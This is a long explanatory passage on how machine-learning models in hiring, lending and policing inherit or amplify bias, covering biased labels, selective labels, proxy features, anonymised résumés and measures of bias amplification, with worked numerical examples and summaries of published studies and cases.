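Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, added a known amount of bias to real admissions scores to see how much of it a model would learn. They used 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated these scores as the truth. They then raised men's scores by an average of b points, lowered women's by the same amount, and trained a model on the altered scores. The model received embeddings of the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts, but no field for gender.

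To measure the model's bias, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. The bias is the average score of the male versions minus that of the female versions. Isley and colleagues prove that, for a model that fits the altered scores perfectly,

bias = bias with unaltered scores + 2b × g

where g is how much the switch from female to male cues raises the probability, judged from the embedding, that the applicant is a man. They estimated g at 0.91, so about nine-tenths of the added bias gets through. At the highest setting, b = 2.5, almost no women remained in the top 20%. The true scores of the selected group fell as well, because less qualified men displaced more qualified women. If g were zero, none of the added bias would reach this measure. A model that used only 396 criteria chosen with admissions staff, which revealed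 little about gender, showed almost no bias on it.

The first term in the formula can be nonzero even if the labels are fair. Before the researchers altered any scores, their model favoured the female versions by 0.64 points, although the officers had given similar scores to men and women who were alike on the 396 criteria. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings did not capture something relevant that was more common among women, and that the model used female cues as a proxy for it.

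### What Amazon's tool learned

This second explanation is relevant to the best-known case in hiring, a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. The public account comes from Jeffrey Dastin's 2018 Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, which relied on five anonymous people familiar with the project. They said a team began work in 2014 and built 500 models, each for a specific job function and location, using some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

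By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed". Amazon corrected for the terms it had found, but the sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

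Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but the company didn't dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations. Dastin gives no figure for the size of the penalty or the number of women it affected. He reports that the models learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, but he doesn't say what label they were predicting. People usually attribute the penalty to biased hiring decisions, but it could also have come from the small number of women in the data or, as Isley and colleagues suggest, from missing information that was relevant to the job and correlated with gender. The published facts aren't enough to determine the cause.

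### Choosing what to predict

If an employer trains a model on past hiring decisions, it learns to imitate the recruiters, including any who preferred men. The employer could instead train it on how well employees performed, but someone has to decide what counts as good performance. Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on work by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If immigrants in the company's city tend to be poorer and live further from work, traffic and unreliable trains will make them late more often. The model would then rate them lower even if they do better work.

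The same problem arises whenever developers train a model on a recorded outcome in place of the one they care about. A hospital may want to find the patients who most need extra care but train its model on medical spending. On average, white patients spend more than equally sick Black patients, as Isley and colleagues note, so the model would underestimate Black patients' needs.

### When biased decisions produce the opposite bias

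An employer can also observe who "performed well" only among the people it hired, just as a bank sees repayment only from people it lent to. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, school placement, credit and hiring. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that a model trained on such outcomes can favor the group that was originally discriminated against.

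Suppose groups A and B contain equally good borrowers. Among applicants with identical files, the chance of repaying is spread evenly from 0 to 100% in both groups. A loan officer interviews these applicants and judges each one's chance correctly, but she accepts As above 50% and Bs only above 70%. The accepted As therefore average 75%, and the accepted Bs average 85%. The bank gives a model the files and group membership, but not her interview impressions. What the model learns depends on the outcome it is trained to predict and on whose records the bank includes.

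| Label | Records used | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | All applicants | 50% | 30% |
| Repaid | Accepted applicants only | 75% | 85% |
| Accepted and repaid | All applicants, with refusals counted as failures | 37.5% | 25.5% |

A model inherits the officer's bias if it is trained on her acceptances or counts her refusals as failures, because both put her decisions into the label. But a model trained on whether accepted borrowers repaid scores Bs with this file above As with the same file. If the bank lends to anyone with a score above 80%, it will accept all of these Bs and none of the As.

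Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They prove that the more biased the lender is against B, the higher the model scores B. If the officer had used a cutoff of 50 for both groups, the model would have scored both at 75%. The theorem doesn't imply that the model is fair or accurate, or that B always scores higher than A. On average, applicants with this file would repay only 50% of the time, so if a bank expected 85% of the Bs to repay, many of its borrowers would default and it would lose a lot of money.

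The result depends on several assumptions. The officer must know something about the applicants that isn't in the data. If she judged by the file alone, she would treat all Bs with the same file alike, and the accepted ones would be no better than the rest. She must also discriminate by setting a higher bar for Bs, while still being able to tell which Bs are likely to repay. If she couldn't judge Bs at all and accepted 30% of them at random, the accepted Bs would repay 50% of the time and the model would score Bs well below As. Rambachan and Roth show that the result holds despite some random error in the officer's judgment, but they warn that stereotypes or less accurate judgments about one group could change it.

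The recorded outcome must also be free of bias. Suppose an employer selects people the way this lender does, so that the As and Bs it hires deserve average performance ratings of 75 and 85. If a manager marks every B down by 15 points, the recorded averages become 75 and 70, and the model favours A again.

The model must also have access to each person's group or be able to infer it from the other features. Otherwise, more human bias may move the gap in either direction. The theorem also assumes plenty of data and no attempt to correct for the missing applicants. The same logic applies to favouritism. If the officer had accepted Bs above 30, the accepted Bs would have averaged 65, and the model would have scored them below the As.

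Rambachan and Roth used New York police records from 2008 to 2013 to test how a model is affected when the officers behind its training data search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion. They deleted some of the recorded searches to imitate officers with different levels of bias. As the simulated bias rose, models trained to predict whether a search would find contraband put fewer Black pedestrians in the half they rated riskier. Models trained to predict whether a pedestrian would be searched, or would be searched and found with contraband, put more Black pedestrians in that half. Because the researchers set the amount of bias themselves, the test supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs in practice.

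### Features that are less accurate for one group

A feature can be less accurate for one group than for another. Thin credit files, which contain few past accounts, are a common example in lending. The formula for statistical discrimination from the first section shows the effect on a model that knows each person's group. Suppose both groups average 60 on some measure of ability, but the weight w on a person's own score is 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B, because the score is less reliable for B. With a score of 90, an applicant from A gets a prediction of 84 and an applicant from B gets 72. If the employer requires a prediction of 80, applicants from A need a score of at least 85. No applicant from B can qualify, because even the maximum score of 100 gives a prediction of 76.

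If the model can't distinguish the groups, it gives everyone's scores the same weight. It then relies too heavily on B's noisy scores and makes more mistakes about Bs, both rejecting capable people and accepting people who will fail.

Errors can also run consistently in one direction. An arrest record, for example, depends on where the police are as well as on what a person did. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) compares two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each one was more likely to lead to arrest. A model trained to predict offences could use neighbourhood to correct for this. But a model trained to predict arrests will give that person a higher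 risk score, because heavy policing makes another arrest more likely.

So an extra feature can make a model better at predicting the label but worse at predicting the true outcome, which is what its users care about. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, in linear models, leaving a feature out helps if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. This condition is hard to check because researchers usually have no record of the true outcome.

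### Too few examples

A group's small share of the training data matters most when the same feature means different things in different groups. Suppose that among people who recently moved house, 60% of those in group A repay their loans, compared with 90% in group B. If 95% of the recent movers in the training data are from group A, a model that can't distinguish the groups will predict a 61.5% chance of repayment for every recent mover. This is nearly right for group A but far too low for group B. Adding movers from group B until the groups were equal in size would raise the prediction to 75%, which is still 15 points too low for group B.

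A model given each person's group can learn separate rates if it has enough cases. With only 20 Bs who moved, chance alone could put their observed repayment rate anywhere from about 75% to 100%. If recent movers repay at the same rate in both groups, the model can learn that rate from the As and will predict it correctly for the Bs, even if its training data includes no Bs who moved.

### Which faults cause the most unfairness

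Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared some of these faults by adding them to existing data. They ran eight tests on seven data sets, including loans, census records and medical images. In one set of experiments they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In another they kept the group but changed some of its members' good labels, such as "good credit risk", to bad ones. They left the test data unchanged.

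Their main measure, equal opportunity, considers only people whose true label is good. It is the share of these people that the model correctly identifies in the advantaged group, minus the share in the disadvantaged group. The table gives this gap in percentage points for five of the tests. The last column shows how well the other features predict group membership, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

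| Outcome and groups compared | No added fault | Whole group removed | 20% of good labels changed | All good labels changed | Strength of proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, men and women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Disease on a chest X-ray, men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Good credit risk, over 25 and younger | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Employment, white and other | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
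| No reoffending, white and Black | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |

Removing the whole group from the training data widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight tests. Changing a fifth of the group's favorable labels did so in four, and changing all of them did so in six. In the income data, mislabeling a fifth of the high-earning women did as much damage as leaving out every woman.

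Wrong labels did the most harm where the other features revealed group membership, which matches the formula from Isley and colleagues. Race was harder to infer in the employment data, so the wrong labels also made the model miss more of the white people who had jobs. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most closely related to the protected trait, wrong labels had less effect on the gap.

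They conclude that research overemphasises underrepresentation, though they warn against using this as a reason to neglect inclusion. They also suggest that when labels are biased, leaving a group out of the training data may be better for its members. The evidence for this is weak. When a fifth of the labels were changed, leaving the group out produced a smaller gap in six of the eight tests, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

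The ranking of faults may not carry over to other data. Leaving a group out of the data does little harm if its members follow the same patterns as everyone else, which may have been the case in most of these data sets. The researchers also chose how many labels to change, and nobody knows how many are wrong in a typical bank's or employer's files. They didn't test selective labels or features that are less accurate for one group.

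Biased labels are also the hardest of these faults for a company to notice. Companies often test a model on records held back from training, but those records come from the same source and contain the same bias, so a model that has learned the bias will score well. St George's had the same problem in 1979, when it judged its program by how closely the results matched the selection panel's.

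## Does removing race and sex from the data prevent discrimination?

Deleting race and sex from biased records before training usually leaves proxies for them in the remaining features. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this problem redundant encoding, because other data record the trait a second time. Its example is redlining, the practice of refusing or limiting financial services in certain neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls removing such traits "ineffective" for this reason. That is a little too harsh, as some arithmetic shows.

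### How a deleted trait comes back

Suppose loan officers used to score applicants from 0 to 1 and docked everyone in group B 0.20 points for no good reason. Groups A and B are the same size and differ only in where they live. Postcode 1 is home to 80% of B and 20% of A, and everyone else lives in postcode 2. A bank trains a model on the old scores and gives it postcode but not group. The model's best prediction is the average score in each postcode. In postcode 1, 80% of the people are from B, so the average penalty is 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16. In postcode 2, where 20% of the people are from B, it is 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04.

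| Points docked | Postcode 1 | Postcode 2 | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, loan officers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B, loan officers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Group A, blind model | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.064 |
| Group B, blind model | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.136 |

The gap between the groups shrinks from 0.20 to 0.072, which is 36% of the original. But the average penalty across all applicants is still 0.10, because the model has only redistributed the penalty by postcode. Bs in postcode 2 now lose 0.04 instead of 0.20, while As in postcode 1 lose 0.16, although the loan officers never penalised them.

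In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) derive the general rule for regressions that use a stand-in for the true group. The effect assigned to each value of the stand-in is a weighted average of the true groups' effects. The weights are each group's share of the people with that value, here 80% and 20%.

A cutoff can turn a small remaining gap in scores into a large gap in approvals. Suppose every applicant deserves a score of 0.95 and the bank lends above 0.86. The model gives 0.79 to everyone in postcode 1 and 0.91 to everyone in postcode 2, so the bank accepts only applicants from postcode 2, who make up 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.25, although the groups' average scores differ by only 0.072.

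More features bring the gap back towards 0.20. A second feature, such as a shop or a type of phone contract, might also be shared by 80% of B and 20% of A and be unrelated to postcode within each group. Among people with both features, 94% would be from B. The model would dock people 0.188 if they had both features, 0.10 if they had just one, and 0.012 if they had neither. The gap would then be 0.106. The table continues the calculation for more features of the same kind.

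| Number of proxies | Surviving gap | Share of the original gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.072 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.106 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.132 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.162 | 81% |
| 10 | 0.190 | 95% |

With ten proxies, the model can predict almost everyone's group, so it wrongly penalises few members of A and puts nearly the whole penalty back on B. Adding real features also shifts the penalty back to B, but more slowly, because they overlap. A telephone area code, for instance, may add little information to a postcode. In a 2020 article in the *Iowa Law Review*, Prince and Schwarcz argue that proxy discrimination will become a more fundamental problem for the law as data sets grow and AI improves.

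### Proxies made of several features

The bank could also delete postcode. That works when a single feature reveals a person's group, but sometimes only a combination of features does, and a lender that checks them one at a time will miss it. Suppose everyone in group B is either a young homeowner or an older tenant, and everyone in group A is either a young tenant or an older homeowner. If the four types are equally common, neither age nor housing alone reveals anything about a person's group, but the two together reveal it perfectly.

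Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, give an example based on German credit data. Their model rates a man they call Yahya a good credit risk. His age, savings, loan length, loan purpose and marital status are enough to guarantee that rating, so changing his recorded sex wouldn't affect it. The decision therefore passes a common test for bias. But Yahya is single and wants to buy a car. The data contain no single women borrowing for a car, so among real applicants, the facts that earned him the rating apply only to men.

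Regulators and researchers who want to check for discrimination but don't know people's race combine clues to estimate it. A standard method multiplies the evidence from a person's first name, surname and address. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and a person's surname is equally common in both, their first name is three times as common in B, and their address is four times as common in B. The odds that the person is from B are then 1 × 3 × 4 = 12 to 1, or about 92%, while the address alone, the strongest clue, would give 80%. The method assumes that the clues are independent within each group, which is often false, for example when relatives who share a surname live near each other.

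Xin and colleagues tried the method on 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose self-reported race was on file. It put 81% of them in the correct one of five racial categories, while labelling everyone white would have been correct for 67%. It misclassified about 35% of the Black voters, most of them as white. A lending model could include the same three facts without a race field, although most lenders would be wary of using names.

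### Measuring how much the features reveal

Researchers usually measure proxy strength by training a second model to predict the protected trait from the other features. They report the model's performance as an AUC (area under the curve). If one person is picked at random from each group, the AUC is the chance that the model ranks the person from the group it is meant to identify higher, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Postcode alone gives 0.80 in the example above.

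Ceccon and colleagues used this measure in their experiments with wrong labels. In US census records, the other features predicted with an AUC of 0.99 whether someone was married. To weaken the proxies, they deleted the feature most closely correlated with the trait, retrained the predictor, and repeated this until the predictor did no better than chance. This can take many deletions when the data has strong proxies.

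A high AUC shows that a model could reconstruct the trait, but the model may not do so. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* therefore counts something as a proxy only if it correlates closely with the trait and has a real influence on the model's output. If the old scores in the postcode example had contained no penalty, a model trained on them would have had no penalty to learn for postcode 1, however well postcode predicted group.

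In a January 2026 audit, *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari examined the records of 30,000 credit customers in Taiwan. They trained models to predict default, then tried to predict each customer's sex from the other features. The AUC reached 0.65 at most. Prediction worked better with age and marital status than with financial features alone, but credit limits and recent bills also gave some information about sex. The default models scored close to ideal on standard fairness measures, including the ratio between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions.

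The audit by Navya and colleagues shows that deleting the sex field leaves some information about sex behind, even in purely financial records. It doesn't establish their conclusion that the standard measures missed a deep bias. An AUC of 0.65 is modest, the same as a single yes-or-no feature would give if 65% of one group and 35% of the other had it. With groups of equal size, such a feature would reproduce only 9% of a gap like the one in the postcode example. The near-equal rates are also evidence against a large effect on women.

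An average can also miss a feature that gives away only a few people. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, published a method in November 2026 that looks for such pockets. It splits a feature's values into ranges or categories, finds the one where members of a group are most concentrated, and flags the feature if their share there reaches

kπ / (1 − π + kπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants. The lender chooses k, which is how many times more common the range must be among members than among everyone else. A fixed cutoff would be much less sensitive to small groups. If a range had to be 95% members, it would need to be 19 times as common among members when the group is half of all applicants, but 614 times as common when the group is 3%.

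In one simulation, a group made up 20% of the population but 91% of the people in one range of a feature. The feature's AUC was 0.52, barely above chance, but Sharma's method flagged it easily. On census data, one average measure rated "born in the United States" as more informative about who was Asian or Pacific Islander than "born in China", "born in India" or "born in Vietnam". Sharma's method flagged the three Asian birthplaces.

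Which features the method flags depends heavily on the lender's choice of k. Postcode 1 is four times as common in group B as in group A, so the method would flag it with k at 3 but not at 19. Sharma uses both values in different tests. The method also checks one feature at a time, so it would miss the homeowners and tenants. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has patent applications pending on it.

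### Résumés without names

Employers often take names off job applications to prevent discrimination. Two studies from September 2026 used large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to test how much the remaining text reveals.

For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. The versions differed only in a section on community work, activities and interests, which hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or at none. Earlier work had found that most clues to applicants' backgrounds came from the languages they listed, so every résumé listed only English. Nine models then predicted each applicant's background, with the option of answering that it was unclear.

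The models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time overall. They were always right when the cues were explicit. With the faintest cues, the best model was right 69% of the time and the worst 8.6%, below the 20% expected from guessing at random among the five backgrounds. The overall figure depends heavily on how strong the researchers made the planted cues, and real résumés may contain more or fewer cues. Chen and Xiao also had the models score the résumés for suitability and found no detectable effect of background.

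Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave language models 30 real job-seeker profiles from a German matching company, with all personal details removed. They paired each profile with 40 male and female, German and Turkish names, and added no other cues. Each model wrote 1,200 résumés, one for every combination. The researchers then deleted the names, replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones, and trained a simple classifier on word frequencies to predict what kind of name each résumé had been written for.

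| Model that wrote the résumés | AUC for sex | AUC for German or Turkish name |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.900 | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.915 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 3, 8B version | 0.754 | 0.503 |

The résumés revealed a lot about applicants' sex and almost nothing about their ethnicity. Much of the leak came from a choice between synonyms. German has several words for a specialist, including the masculine "Fachmann", the feminine "Fachfrau" and the neutral "Fachkraft". ChatGPT tended to use "Fachkraft" for women and a gendered form for men. The cleaning step merged "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" into one neutral form but kept "Fachkraft" separate, so the choice of word still revealed the applicant's sex. On average, the classifier for ChatGPT's résumés relied on only about five words, and a better list of synonyms might have prevented much of this leak.

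The weak result for ethnicity is consistent with Chen and Xiao's findings. The résumés in their study described different activities for people of different backgrounds, while the German and Turkish applicants had identical profiles, and the models added little that set them apart. A more sophisticated classifier might also have found differences that word counts miss. Leininger and colleagues stress that leakage alone isn't evidence of biased hiring, because bias depends on how the employer's screening system uses the leaked information.

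### A college's default rate

In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced that the student lender Earnest Operations would pay $2.5 million to resolve allegations about its lending. According to the office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), Earnest's model used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan defaults associated with a particular college. The office alleged that this proxy produced a disparate impact on approvals and loan terms because it was more likely to count against Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones.

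The problem is the same as with postcode 1. Suppose two applicants have the same income, debts and payment record, but one attended a college where 4% of borrowers default and the other a college where 15% do. The second applicant gets a lower score because more of the other borrowers from their college defaulted. A white graduate of the second college loses points too, just as the As in postcode 1 did.

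The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes a scorecard for refinancing student loans. People, not a learning algorithm, chose its features and weights, believing they would predict default. Those features included this proxy, the default rate, until Earnest removed it in September 2017. But the office also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. If so, the model could have copied bias from those decisions, as the program at St George's copied its selectors' bias.

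The office also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. It said that when staff turned someone down, they chose the reason from a menu that sometimes left out some of the education features, so an applicant might not have learned that her college had counted against her. Earnest denies the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to keep the default rate and school rank out of its current and future models, and to test its lending models every year.

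The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the claims. The published documents don't give the size of the disparity or establish whether the default rate helped predict who would repay.

### When a proxy is also a good predictor

If a college's default rate does help predict repayment, dropping it makes the predictions less accurate. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019) gives the example of a loan applicant whose employment history lists "nurse", which makes it likely that the applicant is a woman. But employment also matters to whether she can repay, so a bank that removes it will judge applicants less well. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, whom Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes, argue that withholding proxies often removes relevant, justified criteria. In their view, the only way to ensure that decisions don't systematically disadvantage protected groups is to accept lower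 accuracy overall.

Removing a proxy can reduce a model's accuracy only slightly. In one of Sharma's tests, a model predicted which Californians earned more than $50,000. His method flagged education as a proxy for a census category called "some other race", whose members made up about 12% of the sample but at least 29% of the people without a high-school diploma. Removing education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma also tried adjusting the education feature so that it revealed less about race, and several versions kept between half and nine-tenths of its contribution to accuracy.

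If the labels are biased, as with arrest records, the measured loss of accuracy may not be real. Without postcode, the bank's model would predict the loan officers' scores less accurately but what applicants deserved more accurately.

When the labels are sound, however, removing a proxy can hurt the people it was meant to protect. Suppose 100 women with short credit histories apply for loans at a bank that requires a repayment rate of at least 86%. Forty of them are nurses, who repay 94% of the time, and the other 60 repay 76% of the time. If the bank's model uses occupation, it accepts the nurses. Without occupation, the model can't distinguish them from the other women, so it predicts the average rate of 83% for all 100 and the bank refuses everyone. Men with long credit histories are unaffected. If the women's repayment rates were slightly higher and the average passed 86%, the bank would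 accept all 100, including the 60 who still fell below its threshold.

Leaving out the protected trait can do similar damage, as it did to the recent movers in group B, whose scores were far too low. Gillis (2022) simulated credit pricing with mortgage data and argues that disparities may increase when lenders exclude protected characteristics. But the harm doesn't always fall on the disadvantaged group. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) trace relatively favourable pricing for men and Black borrowers to miscalibration in a lending model that excluded protected traits.

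A model can keep a useful proxy without using what it reveals about group. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose training the model with the protected trait included, then ignoring differences in that trait when scoring new applicants. In the postcode example, a model trained on both group and postcode assigns the whole 0.20 penalty to group and none to postcode. The bank then scores everyone as if they had the average group value, which lowers every score by 0.10 and leaves no gap between the groups. If living in postcode 1 did lower the chance of repayment by 0.05, the model would keep that penalty, and a gap of 0.03 would remain between the groups.

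Pope and Sydnor's approach keeps predictions more accurate than banning contested features outright, but the bank must know which group each person in its training data belongs to, and US lenders generally may not collect an applicant's race except for mortgages.

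## When does a model amplify bias, and when does it only copy it?

Whether a model amplifies bias depends on what it is compared with. The baseline can be the training labels, the true outcomes, the human decisions that the model replaces, or an earlier version of the same model. The same system can amplify bias relative to one baseline and reduce it relative to another.

### One gap, four baselines

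Suppose a bank trains a model on whether past borrowers repaid. The model accepts 75% of applicants from group A and 55% from group B, a gap of 20 percentage points.

| Baseline | Group A | Group B | Gap in points | The model's gap is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels (past borrowers who repaid) | 90% | 94% | −4 | wider, and reversed |
| True outcomes (applicants who would repay) | 85% | 80% | 5 | wider |
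| Loan officers (applicants they accepted) | 70% | 40% | 30 | narrower |
| Last year's model (applicants it accepted) | 70% | 60% | 10 | wider |

The model's gap is a third smaller than the loan officers' gap but four times the real difference in repayment, so the bank can accurately cite the first figure and a critic the second. Someone deciding whether to replace the officers needs to compare the model with them, while an engineer looking for a fault in the training needs to compare it with the labels. The true outcomes matter most to the applicants, but the bank observes them only for the people it accepted. An earlier version of a model, such as a language model, is a useful baseline for finding out what a later stage of training changed.

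In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) measured how closely the pronouns chosen by FitBERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, followed the occupation in a sentence. They compared the same model answers with several baselines. The amplification score was 0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she" in every occupation, and 0.037, with a margin of error of 0.031, against Wikipedia, which was part of the training text. Against US labor statistics for 2016, the score was −0.125, so the model reduced bias by that baseline. That negative score is an average across occupations. The model leaned towards "he" in general, which increased the bias for some occupations and reduced it for others.

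### Measuring amplification

In 2017, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues proposed an influential measure for models that label photographs. It is the share of women (or men) in the pictures that a model labels with some activity, minus the same share in the training data. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) reports that women in one data set were twice as likely as men to be the person cooking, and five times as likely in the model's predictions. That would raise women's share of the cooks from 67% to 83%.

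This measure mixes two errors. A model may use a person's sex to predict that she is cooking, or use the cooking to predict that the person is a woman. In a case Wang and Russakovsky found, men made up 70% of the people in pictures with keyboards but 83% in a model's predictions. The model detected keyboards in pictures of men less often than they appeared, but it labelled 78% of the people in the keyboard pictures as men, so the error came from how it predicted sex.

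A lender's or employer's model predicts an outcome and not the applicant's sex, so the error that matters is the one that runs from group to outcome. Wang and Russakovsky isolate it with a directional measure:

BiasAmp(A→T) = (1 / |A||T|) × Σ [ y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ) ]

A is the protected trait and T is the task, meaning whatever the model predicts. The formula averages over every pair of a group and an outcome, and |A||T| is the number of pairs. Δ is the rate at which the model predicts the outcome for the group, minus the rate at which the group has that outcome in the labels. y is 1 if the group and the outcome occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated, and 0 otherwise. When y is 0, the formula reverses the sign of Δ, because a model also widens the gap when it predicts an outcome too rarely for a group that already has it less often. The result is positive if the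 model widens the gaps in the labels on average, and negative if it narrows them.

### How a threshold turns 20 points into 100

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B succeed at a job. A model that knows only each applicant's group gives everyone in group A a score of 0.6 and everyone in group B a score of 0.4. These scores are perfectly calibrated. But if the employer accepts everyone above 0.5, it accepts all of group A and none of group B.

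| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed, according to the labels | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Accepted | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Δ | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| y | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution to the sum | +0.4 | +0.4 |

The amplification score is the average contribution, 0.4. With two groups and one outcome, the score is half the growth in the gap. Here the gap grew by 80 points, from 20 to 100.

The employer could keep the gap at 20 points by drawing lots, giving each A a 60% chance of acceptance and each B a 40% chance. The amplification score would be zero, but the lottery would make the right decision for only 52% of applicants, compared with 60% for accepting all of group A and none of group B. With so little information, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes also widens the gap most, so a model can amplify bias without malfunctioning.

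The result changes if the employer adds a test that correctly identifies who will succeed 80% of the time in both groups. A member of group A who fails the test now has a 27% chance of success, and a member of group B who passes has a 73% chance, so the model accepts only those who pass. It accepts 56% of group A and 44% of group B, a gap of 12 points. The same threshold now reduces the gap, because the test's errors bring the two pass rates closer together. With a perfect test, the gap would be 20 points again.

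*Mind the Gap* (2024) uses the term "margin complement" for the change in a person's score when a threshold turns it into a 0 or a 1. In the first example, the margin complement is +0.4 for every A, whose score rises from 0.6 to 1, and −0.4 for every B, whose score falls from 0.4 to 0. The paper separates a gap that was already in the scores from one that the threshold adds or removes.

Thresholds also have a large effect in practice. Zhao and colleagues had reported an amplification score of 0.040, using their own measure, for a model that labelled photographs. Wang and Russakovsky noticed that the model labelled 75.6% of people as men when 71.2% were. They moved the threshold to make the two shares match, and the score fell to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' much more elaborate remedy had reduced it only to 0.021.

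### What the scores can miss

The directional measure can miss even the most extreme discrimination. Suppose half of each group succeeds, and a model accepts everyone in group A and nobody in group B. Since the labels show no link between group and success, y is 0 for both groups, and the Δs of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel out, giving a score of zero. *DPA* (2024) demonstrates this flaw in simulations and proposes a measure that avoids it. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) extends directional measurement to model-written image captions.

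Researchers also define "amplification" differently. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) uses the term when a medical language model's differences between patient groups run in the opposite direction from those in clinical notes. Wang and Russakovsky's measure would score such a reversal as a reduction in bias.

Whether a model amplifies bias can even depend on whether the disparity is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose 20% of group A and 10% of group B have a favorable outcome in the data, and a model predicts that outcome for 4% of group A and 1% of group B. The difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 3, but the impact ratio (group B's rate divided by group A's) also falls, from 0.5 to 0.25, which means the relative disparity has grown.

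This may explain two results about COMPAS, a tool for estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) trained logistic regression, a standard prediction formula, on the COMPAS data set and found that the predictions were more biased than the data, as measured by the impact ratio. The paper infers that COMPAS itself probably increases bias by at least as much, because such models predict better than COMPAS. But Wang and Russakovsky had measured COMPAS's own predictions with their directional score and found almost no amplification at nearly every threshold. Both measurements can be correct, but the paper's inference from one model to another is weak.

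COMPAS also shows why an amplification score near zero does not prove that a model is fair. Wang and Russakovsky found a large racial gap in false positives (people the tool rated high-risk who did not reoffend) at every realistic threshold. The amplification score is calculated as if the labels were correct, so a model that exactly reproduces a biased record scores zero. Here, the labels generally come from arrest records.

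### When the group is easier to learn than the task

Thresholds are only part of the explanation, because training can also make a model rely too heavily on group membership. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) studied this with artificial groups, which let the researchers set the amount of bias exactly. They took standard collections of small pictures, such as items of clothing, randomly labeled half of the categories positive and half negative, and trained a model to tell the two apart. They created two groups by inverting the colors of some pictures.

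The researchers inverted a fraction ½ − ε of the positive pictures and ½ + ε of the negative ones. If ε is 0, inversion gives no information about the right answer. If ε is 0.3, 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones are inverted, so inversion is a useful clue even though it has nothing to do with what a picture shows. If ε is ½, inversion alone is enough to determine the answer.

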